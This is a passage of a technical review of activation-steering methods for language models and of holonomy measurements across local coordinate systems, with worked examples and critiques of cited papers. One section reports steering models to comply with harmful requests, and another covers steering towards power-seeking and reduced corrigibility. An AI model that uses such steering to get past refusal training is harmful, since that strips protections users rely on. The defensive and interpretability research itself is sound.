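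If an edit differs from the best one by e, its penalty is higher by eᵀMe. Here e = (0.3, −0.3), so the penalty rises by 0.45, from 0.8 to 1.25. An edit can therefore point far from the best direction and still be nearly as good, provided e lies along directions where the penalty is small.

### Three measures of cost

The simplest choice of M is the identity matrix I. The penalty on an edit is then its squared length, and the best edit is a multiple of w.

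In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) penalize edits more heavily along directions in which activations are usually large. They measure this with the second-moment matrix S, the average of hhᵀ over activations h on reference text. They reason that such directions carry features the model uses often or strongly, so disturbing them does more harm.

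Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure cost at the output instead. They use the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which for small edits is about ½ dᵀGd. With J for the Jacobian, as before, and p for the vector of token probabilities, the matrix is

G = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

The middle factor is the Fisher information of the softmax, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the logits. It gives no penalty to raising every logit equally, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying by J on both sides, an operation called a pullback, converts a penalty on moving the logits into a penalty on moving the activation.

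These measures behave differently under a change of coordinates. If h becomes Ah, the edit d should become Ad, and w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw by the rule for probes. The formula then gives the right edit if M becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀMA⁻¹. G does this for every invertible A, because J becomes JA⁻¹. The identity matrix stays the identity, which is correct only when A is a rotation or reflection, up to an overall scale. The second-moment matrix becomes ASAᵀ, which in general is correct only for the same choices of A.

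To see the difference in the example above, suppose G = diag(4, 1), S is the identity, and A doubles the first coordinate. The table shows the edit that each measure selects in the two equivalent models, with the second model's edit converted back to the original coordinates.

| Measure of cost | Chosen in the original model | Chosen in the rewritten model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
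| Second moment of activations | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.06, 0.94) |
| Output-based G | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) |

The identity happens to agree with G in the rewritten model only because doubling the first coordinate turns this particular G into the identity.

In the residual stream of a Llama-type model, where the exact symmetries are rotations and reflections, all three measures are safe. Inside an attention head, only G is safe, and it loses this advantage in practice. Because G is nearly singular, Wang and colleagues invert G + aI instead, where a is a small number set from G. The added identity depends on the coordinates. They prove that the result still adapts correctly when every coordinate changes by the same factor. It also adapts correctly under rotations, but not under a general A.

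Using S⁻¹ as the penalty would also work in all coordinates. The best edit would then be a multiple of Sw, similar to the earlier conversion of probe weights into a steering vector. But S⁻¹ reflects the opposite assumption about which edits do harm. It penalizes edits lightly in directions where activations vary a lot and heavily where they barely vary, so it discourages unusual activations instead of protecting high-variance directions. Requiring a penalty to work in all coordinates can therefore rule out some choices, but it doesn't determine which kind of side effect to limit.

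### Tests of the output-based measure

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B towards three verb forms, for example from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". In each context, they raised the new form's share of the combined probability of the old and new forms to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They measured side effects as the KL divergence among the tokens outside the verb pairs. They compared two methods only in contexts where both reached the same target.

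Each run took 30 small steps. The GPT-2 runs recomputed G exactly at every step. This required too much computation for the larger models, so their runs used the 50 leading directions of G and held the Jacobian of the intervening layers fixed. Finding those directions still took the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes for each context.

The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's side effect to that of their method, so values above 1 favour their method. For the two larger models, it covers only the early and middle layers.

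| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Same procedure with M = I | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The third row is the most informative because it changes only the measure of cost. It supports the claim that G helps, but the evidence for Qwen comes from a minority of cases, since the version with M = I reached only 23% to 36% of the targets, compared with 68% to 75% for the full method.

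The Jacobian was also essential. When Wang and colleagues left it out and applied the output layer's Fisher information directly at an earlier layer, the edit on the larger models pointed in almost the same direction as w (the cosine was about 0.95 at early and middle layers), so it corrected w very little.

The advantage disappears about 75% of the way through the two larger models. In Llama-3-8B, the method did significantly better in 15 of 17 comparisons at layer 8 and 10 of 18 at layer 16, but in only 1 of 18 at layer 24. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G becoming more uniform. They prove that if a step in the most sensitive direction has κ times the side effect of an equal-sized step in the least sensitive one, the edit with M = I has at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times the minimum side effect. In the small example, κ is 4 and the edit reaches the limit of 1.56.

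This explanation doesn't fit their measurements well. At layer 24 of Llama, κ is about 3,900, so the limit on the gain is nearly 1,000, far above the twofold gains seen elsewhere. κ was similar (4,000) at layer 16, where the method still helped. They also point to how w is spread over the directions with small and large side effects under G. This spread may matter more, because a related measure predicts which cases benefit at the deepest layers, with rank correlations of 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen.

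Another possible cause is the way they apply the edit. The solved direction sometimes makes slow progress towards the target, so they fix the cosine between the edit and w at 0.3 for GPT-2 and 0.5 for the larger models. The formula then determines only the direction of the remainder, the part of the edit perpendicular to w, and not its size. A remainder that is too large can make the edit worse than having none, as the small example shows, though this calculation is not in their paper. The best edit there, (0.2, 0.8), consists of (0.5, 0.5) along w and a remainder of (−0.3, 0.3). Doubling the remainder gives (−0.1, 1.1), which raises the quantity being minimized to 1.25, the same as with no remainder. Tripling it gives (−0.4, 1.4), which raises that quantity to 2.6.

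At the deepest layers of Llama and Qwen, the solved directions have median cosines of 0.82 and 0.87 with w. Forcing the cosine down to 0.5 makes the remainder about 2.5 and 3 times too long. The factor is below 1.8 at the early layers of these models and never exceeds 1.6 in GPT-2, where the method helped at every layer. The factor doesn't match the method's success perfectly, because it is about 2 at Qwen's middle layer, where the method still worked well. The stabilising term aI shortens the solved remainder, so the true break-even point is somewhat above 2. A test that used the solved direction at its own length would settle whether the excess length explains the results.

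The measurements of G also help test the claim that many steering vectors are interchangeable. G's effective rank, a count of directions weighted by their share of the total sensitivity, ranged from 18 to 131 out of 768 in GPT-2 and from 3 to 6 out of 4,096 in the larger models. But Wang and colleagues chose contexts in which the three most likely next tokens were all verb forms from their lists and together had at least 70% of the probability. When so few tokens matter, few directions can change the prediction much. For the larger models, the calculation also included only 50 directions. The result suggests that most directions barely affect one confident prediction, but it doesn't show that the same directions are harmless across prompts.

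The mathematical guarantee covers only the next token in one context, to second order in the size of the edit. G does not measure the edit's effect on later tokens through attention. The experiments test only grammatical changes, which have clear token pairs. Extending them to traits such as honesty, which lack such pairs, would require new definitions of both the target score and the off-target measure.

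### Fixing the length and the angle

Nguyen and colleagues also minimise a quadratic objective, but under a different constraint, so the formula above does not solve their problem. They keep the activation's length fixed and require the edited activation to have a chosen cosine with the target direction. On a globe with the target at the north pole, the edited activation can be anywhere on a given line of latitude. Their method, COAST, starts at the nearest point on that line and moves along it by gradient descent to reduce the objective. They prove that a version with infinitely small steps reaches the point on the line where the objective is lowest.

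For example, let the activation be (0, 0.6, 0.8), with the target along the first coordinate and a required cosine of 0.6. Spherical linear interpolation (Slerp) shrinks the other two coordinates by the same proportion and gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). This is the best edit if changes in all directions carry the same penalty. If the penalty for changing the second coordinate is nine times as large as for the others, it is better to leave that coordinate nearly unchanged. The point (0.6, 0.57, 0.56) has almost the same length and reduces the total penalty from 0.52 to 0.43.

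Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models to comply with harmful requests, counted how often the models complied, and measured accuracy on small versions of six standard benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered with plain addition. COAST also produced up to 30% more compliance than Angular Steering, which rotates activations within one fixed plane.

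Those comparisons change both the length constraint and the measure of cost. Slerp already keeps the length fixed and hits the required angle, so comparing COAST with Slerp isolates the contribution of S:

| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
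| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The differences are tiny, so most of the gain over plain addition seems to come from controlling the length and angle. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes trails Slerp because its gradient steps are too coarse. Better steps might help a little, but nothing in the table suggests they would help a lot.

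They also report that accuracy falls as collateral cost rises, with correlations below −0.9 on every benchmark. Each data point is one method at one steering strength. Stronger steering lowers accuracy and raises the collateral cost no matter which matrix defines it, so the squared length of the edit might correlate with accuracy just as strongly.

COAST's guarantee is exact for the objective it minimises, even when the edit is large. However, that objective is an imperfect measure of how the edit changes the model's behaviour. As the earlier comparison of covariance and the Jacobian showed, a direction in which activations rarely vary can still have a large effect on the output, yet edits along it would incur only a small penalty under S.

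### Whether to preserve length

Methods that rotate activations usually keep their length fixed, on the theory that direction carries the meaning and that an unusual length disrupts the model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested both claims on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for the concepts of truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (with two datasets for sentiment).

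The results supported the first half of the claim. Linear probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes trained on the original activations, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

To test the second half, they steered at about three quarters of each model's depth, at every token position during generation. With r for the activation's length, s for the unit steering direction and v for the unit vector along the part of the activation orthogonal to s, they replaced the activation by

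β r (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

γ is the cosine between the edited vector and the steering direction, and β scales the vector's length. Ordinary spherical steering has β = 1. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. β = 1.2 was the best setting in every run at that angle, but it was also the largest value tested, so the best value may be higher.

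Adding a steering vector s lengthens the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva tested a version that adds just enough of s at each token to reach the required cosine. If the activation starts out orthogonal to s, reaching a cosine of 0.7 this way makes it 1/√0.51 ≈ 1.4 times as long. Spherical steering reaches the same direction but keeps the original length. At high strengths, the additive version had lower perplexity than spherical steering and scored better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

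They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the target concept. This account is incomplete because, in Llama and Qwen, the next layer normalises the stream before reading it, so it receives practically the same input whatever β is. The length matters when that layer adds its result back, since the same addition has less influence on a longer stream. Another possible explanation is that later layers respond badly to an unnatural direction, and a longer stream reduces the effect of their response. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

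Extra length does not always help, either. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector at every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. Length mattered when they forced every token to the same angle, which requires large edits at tokens that start far from that angle. They tested only one layer in each model and one way of computing the steering direction.

A rotation therefore guarantees the length and the angle exactly at any strength, but neither limits how far the output moves.

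### Leaving ordinary prompts alone

All the edits so far act on every prompt, whether or not it needs steering. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead makes the edit depend on the activation h. It replaces h with h + Δh, where Δ is a matrix learned from examples. On harmless prompts Δh should be close to zero, and on malicious ones it should be close to a fixed vector that makes the model refuse.

Suppose the third coordinate of an activation is zero on harmless prompts and nonzero on malicious ones. If a matrix Δ multiplies that coordinate by a refusal vector r, adding its output to the activation leaves the harmless activation (3, 1, 0) unchanged and adds r to the malicious activation (2, 1, 1). The method finds such a matrix by restricting Δ to the null space of the harmless activations.

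This null space, unlike the Jacobian's, depends only on which directions are absent from harmless activations, and the edit does nothing on harmless prompts. If Δh is exactly zero, the output stays exactly the same at any steering strength. The condition also still holds after a change of coordinates A, because AΔA⁻¹ sends Ah to zero whenever Δ sends h to zero.

In practice, activations from enough varied prompts occupy every direction to some extent, so the method has to treat directions with little variation as if they were empty. The protection is therefore only approximate, and stronger steering increases the remaining effect on prompts that should be protected. Which directions count as nearly empty also depends on the choice of coordinates, except under rotations. A harmless prompt unlike the examples, such as a medical question that resembles a request for poison, may have an activation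 outside the protected set. The method also doesn't protect the rest of the model's behaviour on prompts where the steering does take effect.

*AlphaSteer* reports more refusals than earlier steering methods across a wide range of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also reports that activations for harmless prompts stayed largely unchanged as the steering strength increased. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compares *AlphaSteer* with a method that adjusts the steering strength separately for each token, and finds a worse trade-off for *AlphaSteer* on all three models tested, especially Qwen 2.5 7B. The developers of the competing method ran this comparison with their own implementation of *AlphaSteer*, so an independent test would be more convincing.

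### Protecting attention

A steering edit can also damage a model by shifting its attention to the wrong tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies this for edits to queries, where the effect is easy to isolate. Adding λr to a query changes the attention score of a token with key k by λ r · k/√d_k, where d_k is the head size. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the edit affects attention only if r · k differs between tokens.

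They found that a head typically puts 80% of its attention on a few tokens, which they call the focus set, and they call the other tokens the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus set to the tail, and more so at higher strengths. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

The obvious remedy is to remove from r every direction along which keys vary. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation restored general performance, but it also eliminated most of the steering effect.

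Luo and colleagues therefore developed SKOP, which is more selective. They collect the differences between focus keys and tail keys in each head from a set of ordinary tasks, and find the directions that account for 90% of the total squared size of these differences. They project these directions out of r only in the 20% of heads where r would disturb the differences most, and leave r unchanged in the rest.

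The SKOP paper describes the method as preserving the balance between focus and tail tokens while allowing attention to move within each set. Taken literally, this is impossible if the protection is complete. If r leaves the gap between every focus token and every tail token unchanged, it changes all the scores by the same amount, so the attention pattern stays the same. SKOP can steer through a protected head only because it removes 90% of the differences.

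Suppose two focus tokens have keys (2, 1) and (2, 0), and a tail token has key (0, 0). The direction (0.966, 0.257) accounts for about 95% of the squared differences, so SKOP removes it from r, leaving only the part along (−0.257, 0.966). A unit step in that direction changes the focus tokens' products with r by about +0.45 and −0.51, and leaves the tail token's unchanged. Attention moves mainly from the second focus token to the first, though each one's gap to the tail also changes a little.

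On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this partial protection recovered most of the lost performance. In the table, an AI judge scored power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 1 to 4, and the TruthfulQA score combines truthfulness and informativeness.

| Measure | No steering | Query steering | Query steering with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
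| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |

The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. For consistency, Luo and colleagues applied methods that act on attention heads to every head in every layer. Li and colleagues typically applied Inference-Time Intervention to 48 selected heads, and applying it to every head lowered accuracy on school mathematics to 20.6%. Luo and colleagues also set each method's strength to maximise its steering score, which disadvantages methods whose side effects grow quickly with strength. The use of every head doesn't affect the comparison between query steering with and without SKOP, and SKOP also did better in a test over a range of strengths.

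The benefit was larger in long texts, where a model has to find a few relevant words among many. Luo and colleagues steered the same model to put its answers in quotation marks while it retrieved a fact from a 16,000-token text. Retrieval accuracy fell from 97.8% to 72.6% with query steering and to 88.2% with SKOP. The model followed the formatting instruction in 71.6% of cases with SKOP and 36.4% without it. At 1,000 tokens, SKOP's formatting score was slightly lower than query steering's, at 84.6% against 88.5%.

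Because scores are linear in the query, SKOP protects the removed directions within a head at any steering strength. But this protection covers only the key differences that appeared in the calibration tasks, and only when the head's input is otherwise unchanged. An edit in one layer changes the inputs to later layers, and therefore their keys. Rescaling a pair of query and key coordinates also changes which directions SKOP selects as leading, even though it doesn't change the condition for r to leave a given gap unchanged.

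### Steering several traits at once

Adding several steering vectors also causes problems because their combined length grows and vectors that are not perpendicular interfere with one another. Suppose we measure one trait along v₁ = (1, 0) and another along v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), and want to raise both by 1. Adding the two vectors gives (0.4, 0.8), which raises each trait by only 0.4 because each vector partly cancels the other. If v₂ were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the sum would raise each trait by 1.6.

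One remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular before adding them. If v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), subtracting from v₂ its component along v₁ and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1), so the sum becomes (1, 1). This raises the first trait by 1 but the second by 1.4. Starting with v₂ would instead raise the first by 1.4 and the second by 1, so the result depends on the order in which the editor handles the traits.

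The least-cost rule avoids this. Put the gradients of all the target scores into the columns of a matrix W and the desired changes into a vector c. If the gradients are linearly independent, the cheapest edit that achieves every change to first order is

d = M⁻¹W (WᵀM⁻¹W)⁻¹ c

With M = I, the edit is (1, 0.5) when v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and (1, 2) when v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both edits raise each trait by exactly 1, but the second is twice as long. When two traits oppose each other, raising both requires a much larger edit. Shrinking the edited activation back to its original length would limit the size, but would also change how much the edit raises each trait.

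### Following the curve of natural activations

Steering along a fixed direction works poorly when a concept's values lie on a curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop. If Monday and Thursday are three sevenths of a circle apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them is less than a quarter of the radius from the centre. No day produces an activation there, and the midpoint is at a fairly similar distance from all seven days. Steering around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

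Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama along a curve fitted to its own activations. They asked it questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28. They reduced these to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer, they replaced the model's activation with successive points along the curve, using 50 points for each pair of start and end values. For comparison, they also steered along a straight line between the same two endpoints.

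Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer smoothly from one day to the next. Moving along a straight line instead made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the line some of it went to unrelated tokens. Results were similar for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances along the two curves. They compared outputs using the Hellinger distance, which is based on the square roots of probabilities. For small changes, the KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, so this is essentially the measure of output change that Wang and colleagues use. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

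| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

So for these concepts, staying among natural activations and keeping the output natural lead to nearly the same path. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this by starting from the output. They searched for activations that would make the output follow its natural curve, and the activations they found followed the bend of the original activation curve. This matters when choosing between the two constraints, because a curve of natural activations requires only recorded activations, while G requires derivatives through the model for every context.

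The method always keeps the activation on the fitted curve, however far the edit goes. But the curve interpolates between averages over prompts, so it may not match any one prompt. Since both methods start and finish at the same points, manifold steering improves only the stages in between. It therefore helps with making a person in a story slightly older, but not with simply changing Monday to Thursday. Fitting the curve also requires examples with a known value of the concept, which are easy to get for ages and weekdays but much harder to get for honesty.

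## Measurements of how local coordinate systems fit together

The weekday curve bends, so the direction that moves Llama from Monday towards Tuesday differs from the one that moves it from Thursday towards Friday. Directions may also change between kinds of text. If a model arranges its features differently in emails, legal documents and code, an editor would have to rotate a steering vector when moving between them, and how much to rotate it might depend on the route. Several researchers have tried to measure this rotation.

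### Carrying a vector around a loop

The researcher first groups activations from similar contexts. In each group, the researcher fits k perpendicular directions that capture much of the variation and uses them as local coordinate axes. Activations near the border between two groups have coordinates in both systems, so the researcher can find the rotation that best converts one set of coordinates into the other.

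To carry a vector from one group to the next, we multiply its coordinates by that rotation. Around a closed path, these rotations multiply into a single matrix H, the loop's holonomy. The distance between H and the identity matrix I measures the net rotation:

‖H − I‖² = tr[(H − I)ᵀ(H − I)] = 2k − 2 tr H

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second step works because HᵀH = I for a rotation, and I has trace k. When k = 2, a rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the squared distance is 4 − 4 cos θ. A net rotation of 30 degrees gives a squared distance of 4 − 4 · 0.866 ≈ 0.54, or a distance of about 0.73. At 90 degrees the trace is zero and the distance is 2.

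The trace is also relevant to steering, because tr H / k is the average cosine, over all directions, between a vector and the version that returns from the loop. This average can be high even when H reverses some directions. If H reverses 2 of 32 axes and leaves the other 30 unchanged, the average cosine is 0.875, but a steering vector along a reversed axis comes back pointing the opposite way.

The choice of axes within each group doesn't affect the distance. Rotating the axes of group A by U_A and those of group B by U_B changes R, the rotation that carries vectors from A to B, into U_B R U_Aᵀ. In the product around a loop, each intermediate U is multiplied by its transpose and cancels, as A and A⁻¹ did in the two-layer network. For a loop that starts in group A, H becomes U_A H U_Aᵀ, which has the same trace.

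### Gauge fixing on a spanning tree

We can represent each group as a point and join neighbouring groups by an edge. A spanning tree is a subset of the edges that connects all the points without forming a loop. Starting from one group, we can follow the tree and choose each new group's axes so that the rotation on every tree edge is the identity. Each edge outside the tree then forms exactly one loop with the tree edges, and its rotation equals that loop's holonomy.

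For example, with three groups and k = 2, the rotation might be 20 degrees from prose to web text, 50 degrees from web text to code, and −40 degrees from code back to prose, so the loop has a net rotation of 30 degrees. If we turn the web-text axes by −20 degrees and the code axes by −70 degrees, the first two edges have a rotation of zero and the last edge has the whole 30 degrees.

A connected network with V groups and E edges has E − V + 1 edges outside the spanning tree. The researcher needs only one number for each of these edges, the distance of its rotation from the identity. If all these distances are zero, no loop in the network produces a net rotation, and one coordinate system fits all the groups.

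When the distances aren't zero, their average depends on the tree. Suppose two triangles share an edge and each has a net rotation of 30 degrees in the same direction. One tree gives the two triangles as loops, so the average is 30 degrees. Another gives one triangle and the outer square, which has a rotation of 60 degrees, so the average is 45. Comparisons of average holonomy between models or layers therefore need care, because their networks can have loops of different lengths.

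### Three obstructions in Llama

Hossein Javidnia's *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* applies this method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Many interpretability researchers look for a single list of feature directions that works in every context. Javidnia asks what could prevent such a list from existing.

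He recorded about 200,000 activations at layer 16 from encyclopaedia articles, web pages and computer code, and sorted them into 128 groups. He gave each group 32 axes, out of a possible 3,072, and linked it to its six nearest neighbours. After he discarded pairs with too few border activations, the largest connected network had 90 groups and 173 edges. A spanning tree uses 89 of these edges, and each of the remaining 84 closes a loop.

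He defines three obstructions, called local jamming, proxy shearing and holonomy. Local jamming occurs when a group has more active features than directions that matter for the model's predictions. Proxy shearing is a mismatch between two ways of converting coordinates from one group to the next, Q and P. Q comes from the border activations, and P comes directly from the overlap between the two sets of axes.

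Javidnia proves lower bounds for jamming and shearing. The jamming bound is on the overlap between n unit vectors in r dimensions, whose squared cosines, summed over all ordered pairs, must total at least n²/r − n. For three vectors in a plane the bound is 1.5, and three vectors at 120 degrees reach it, with six ordered pairs at 0.25 each. Javidnia weights each pair by its effect on the predictions and gets a positive bound in 35 of the 40 groups he analysed. For shearing, he shows that using P in place of Q causes an average squared error of at least 4kλs², where s is the shearing score and λ is the smallest variance of the border activations in any direction. The actual error was typically about eight times this bound.

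He finds no violations of either bound, but violations are algebraically impossible, so this result only checks the code. Whether the jamming score predicts how much features interfere is an open empirical question, and the results vary by model. The correlation between the score and interference was 0.63 in Llama, 0.03 in Qwen2.5-3B and −0.08 in Gemma-2-2B.

He measures holonomy as the distance from the identity divided by √(2k), so a random rotation scores about 1. He describes the scale as running from 0 to 1, but a matrix that reverses every axis scores √2. The average over the 84 loops was 0.554, so a vector carried around a typical loop returns with an average cosine of about 0.69 to its original direction. The holonomy scores for Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B were 0.690 and 0.546, respectively.

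### What produces the holonomy

Javidnia also measured holonomy at other depths in Llama. The last column of the table is calculated from his shearing scores and does not appear in his paper.

| Layer | Loops | Mean holonomy | Median shearing | Holonomy expected from four unrelated mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.668 | 0.262 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 76 | 0.578 | 0.214 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 101 | 0.430 | 0.162 | 0.44 |
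| 16 | 84 | 0.554 | 0.206 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 85 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 80 | 0.588 | 0.225 | 0.59 |

When a mismatch has shearing score s, the cosine between a vector's directions before and after it averages 1 − 2s². If the mismatches on successive edges point in unrelated directions, their average cosines multiply, so the average over four edges is (1 − 2s²)⁴. The expected holonomy is the square root of 1 − (1 − 2s²)⁴. At layer 4, the average cosine is 0.863 for one edge and 0.554 for four, so the expected holonomy is √0.446, or 0.668.

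The agreement is close everywhere except layer 20. The number four is a fitted value rather than a measured loop length, so this is only a rough check. The check suggests that the dip at layer 12 is real, because the dip also appears in the shearing scores, which don't depend on loops. It also suggests that the loops add little information, because disagreements between neighbouring groups accumulate along a path much as unrelated errors would.

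Some of the disagreement is probably due to estimation error. When Javidnia kept only the edges whose conversions he could estimate most reliably, average holonomy fell from 0.554 to 0.456, though only 17 loops remained. The averages were repeatable, ranging from 0.545 to 0.558 when refitted with five random seeds.

Much of the remaining mismatch comes from keeping only 32 axes per group. All the activations lie in the same residual stream, so if each group kept all 3,072 axes, converting coordinates would be exact, P and Q would agree, and every loop would give the identity. Holonomy appears because the 32 most active directions differ from one group to the next. This difference is a real property of the model, but it doesn't show that any particular direction changes meaning between contexts.

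The claim that the score doesn't depend on local coordinates is also flawed. Javidnia multiplies the mismatches PᵀQ around the loop, not the conversions Q. The matrix PᵀQ takes coordinates from group A to group B and back, so it is written entirely in A's coordinates. The mismatch on the next edge is written in B's coordinates, so changes of coordinates don't cancel in the product. For example, if both mismatches are 30-degree rotations, their product is a 60-degree rotation. PCA determines each axis only up to its sign, so one of B's axes could equally well be flipped. This turns B's mismatch into a rotation by −30 degrees, and the product becomes a rotation by zero degrees. Multiplying the Q matrices would avoid the problem. The theorem about spanning trees is correct for any matrices that transform in the standard way, but these mismatches do not.

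As a control, Javidnia replaced the fitted axes with random ones, and average holonomy rose to 1.002, the value for random rotations. This shows, as expected, that neighbouring groups in Llama have more in common than random sets of 32 directions. A more informative control would draw random vectors with the same overall covariance as the activations and group them in the same way. If these also gave a holonomy of about 0.55, the score would reflect the grouping and the covariance rather than anything more specific about the model's features.

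### Loops through images and through layers

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use loops of inputs instead of loops of groups. For each test image, they take the 512 most similar training images, find the plane in which these vary most, and place 12 points on a small circle in that plane. They then track activations around the circle in a small network for handwritten digits and in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They report that holonomy grows with the size of the circle and with depth, rises during training, and correlates with how robust a network is to corrupted or adversarial images.

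However, the published formula appears to give zero for every network. At each step, it collects the activations nearest to the midpoint between two inputs, subtracts a common centre, and uses the same list for both ends. The best rotation of a list onto itself is the identity, so the product around any loop is also the identity. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use this fact to prove that a linear layer has no holonomy, but the argument doesn't need the layer to be linear. Their figures are consistent with a score of zero, since changing the number of points on the circle altered the score by less than 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and they put the numerical floor at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. Unless their code differs from the formula, the correlation with robustness may come from rounding errors.

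Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, propose a test that fits transformers more naturally. The name refers to Wilson loops, which physicists use to measure holonomy. Their loops run through token positions and layers. Information from token j at one layer can reach token i at the next layer by two routes. It can move across by attention and then up through the layer, or up first and then across. The score compares the two:

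κ² = average over v of ‖T_layer T_attn v − T′_attn T′_layer v‖²

Each T is a Jacobian that describes how a small change passes along one side of the loop, and the primes mark the sides on the second route. The vectors v are random. Chang and Chang compare the two routes where they meet, because going all the way around the loop would require reversing two steps, and a transformer's steps often have no inverse.

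Suppose attention passes on only the first coordinate and the layer swaps the two coordinates. Applying attention and then the layer to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), while applying the layer first gives (0, 0). The two results differ by a vector of length 1. Rotating the whole residual stream wouldn't change the score.

Chang and Chang expect high scores to predict where a model will fail on changes that should make no difference, such as renaming a variable in a program or reordering retrieved documents. That is plausible, but the test needs a baseline, because successive layers do different things and there is no reason to expect a healthy transformer to score near zero. They plan to compare with untrained networks and randomised scores, but the 2025 version of their paper contains no measurements.

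### Shuffled paraphrases

*Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, by Bryce Grant and Peng Wang, provides the most serious evidence against reading meaning into holonomy. The paper starts with paraphrases, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower", because a model that represents meaning consistently should treat the two alike.

One experiment used 60 facts with five paraphrases each. It joined the paraphrases of each fact in a loop and joined facts that express the same relation in six more, for 66 loops in total. It then fitted separate local coordinates at each point, aligned neighbouring coordinates by rotation, and measured the holonomy around each loop.

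Grant and Wang measured distances from the identity of between 2.5 and 3.1, compared with about 4 for random rotations. On Javidnia's scale, this is roughly 0.63 to 0.78. They got similar values when they shuffled the paraphrases at random, and no model differed significantly from its shuffled version (p-values from 0.10 to 0.33). By the standard of Javidnia's random-axes control, the same distances would have counted as real structure.

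Shuffling is the better control because it keeps the activations and destroys only the information about which sentences belong together. If the holonomy reflected how a model handles meaning, it should depend on that information. The result shows that scoring below a random rotation is not enough to establish that the holonomy reflects meaning. It doesn't rule out a small dependence, which 60 facts may be too few to detect, and it doesn't directly refute Javidnia, who groups activations by similarity rather than by paraphrase.

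Grant and Wang report a more encouraging result for another loop measure, which they call harmonic mass. They link the two sentences of a paraphrase pair at each layer and link each sentence to itself at the next layer, which forms a square. If the differences along the edges were random, circulation around the square would account for a quarter of their total squared size. The measured share ranged from 0.0001 in Mistral-7B to 0.079 in Llama-2-7B.

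Models with a small share also withstood random edits better. When Grant and Wang added a random vector 0.3 times as long as the activation, Mistral-7B still stated the correct fact in 39.4% of cases and Llama-2-7B in 4.2%. Across six models, the rank correlation between the share and fragility under these edits was 0.90 (p = 0.014). However, most of this correlation comes from the gap between three robust models (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and three fragile ones (GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B). The two groups differ in many other ways, so six models are too few to show that harmonic mass explains the difference in robustness.

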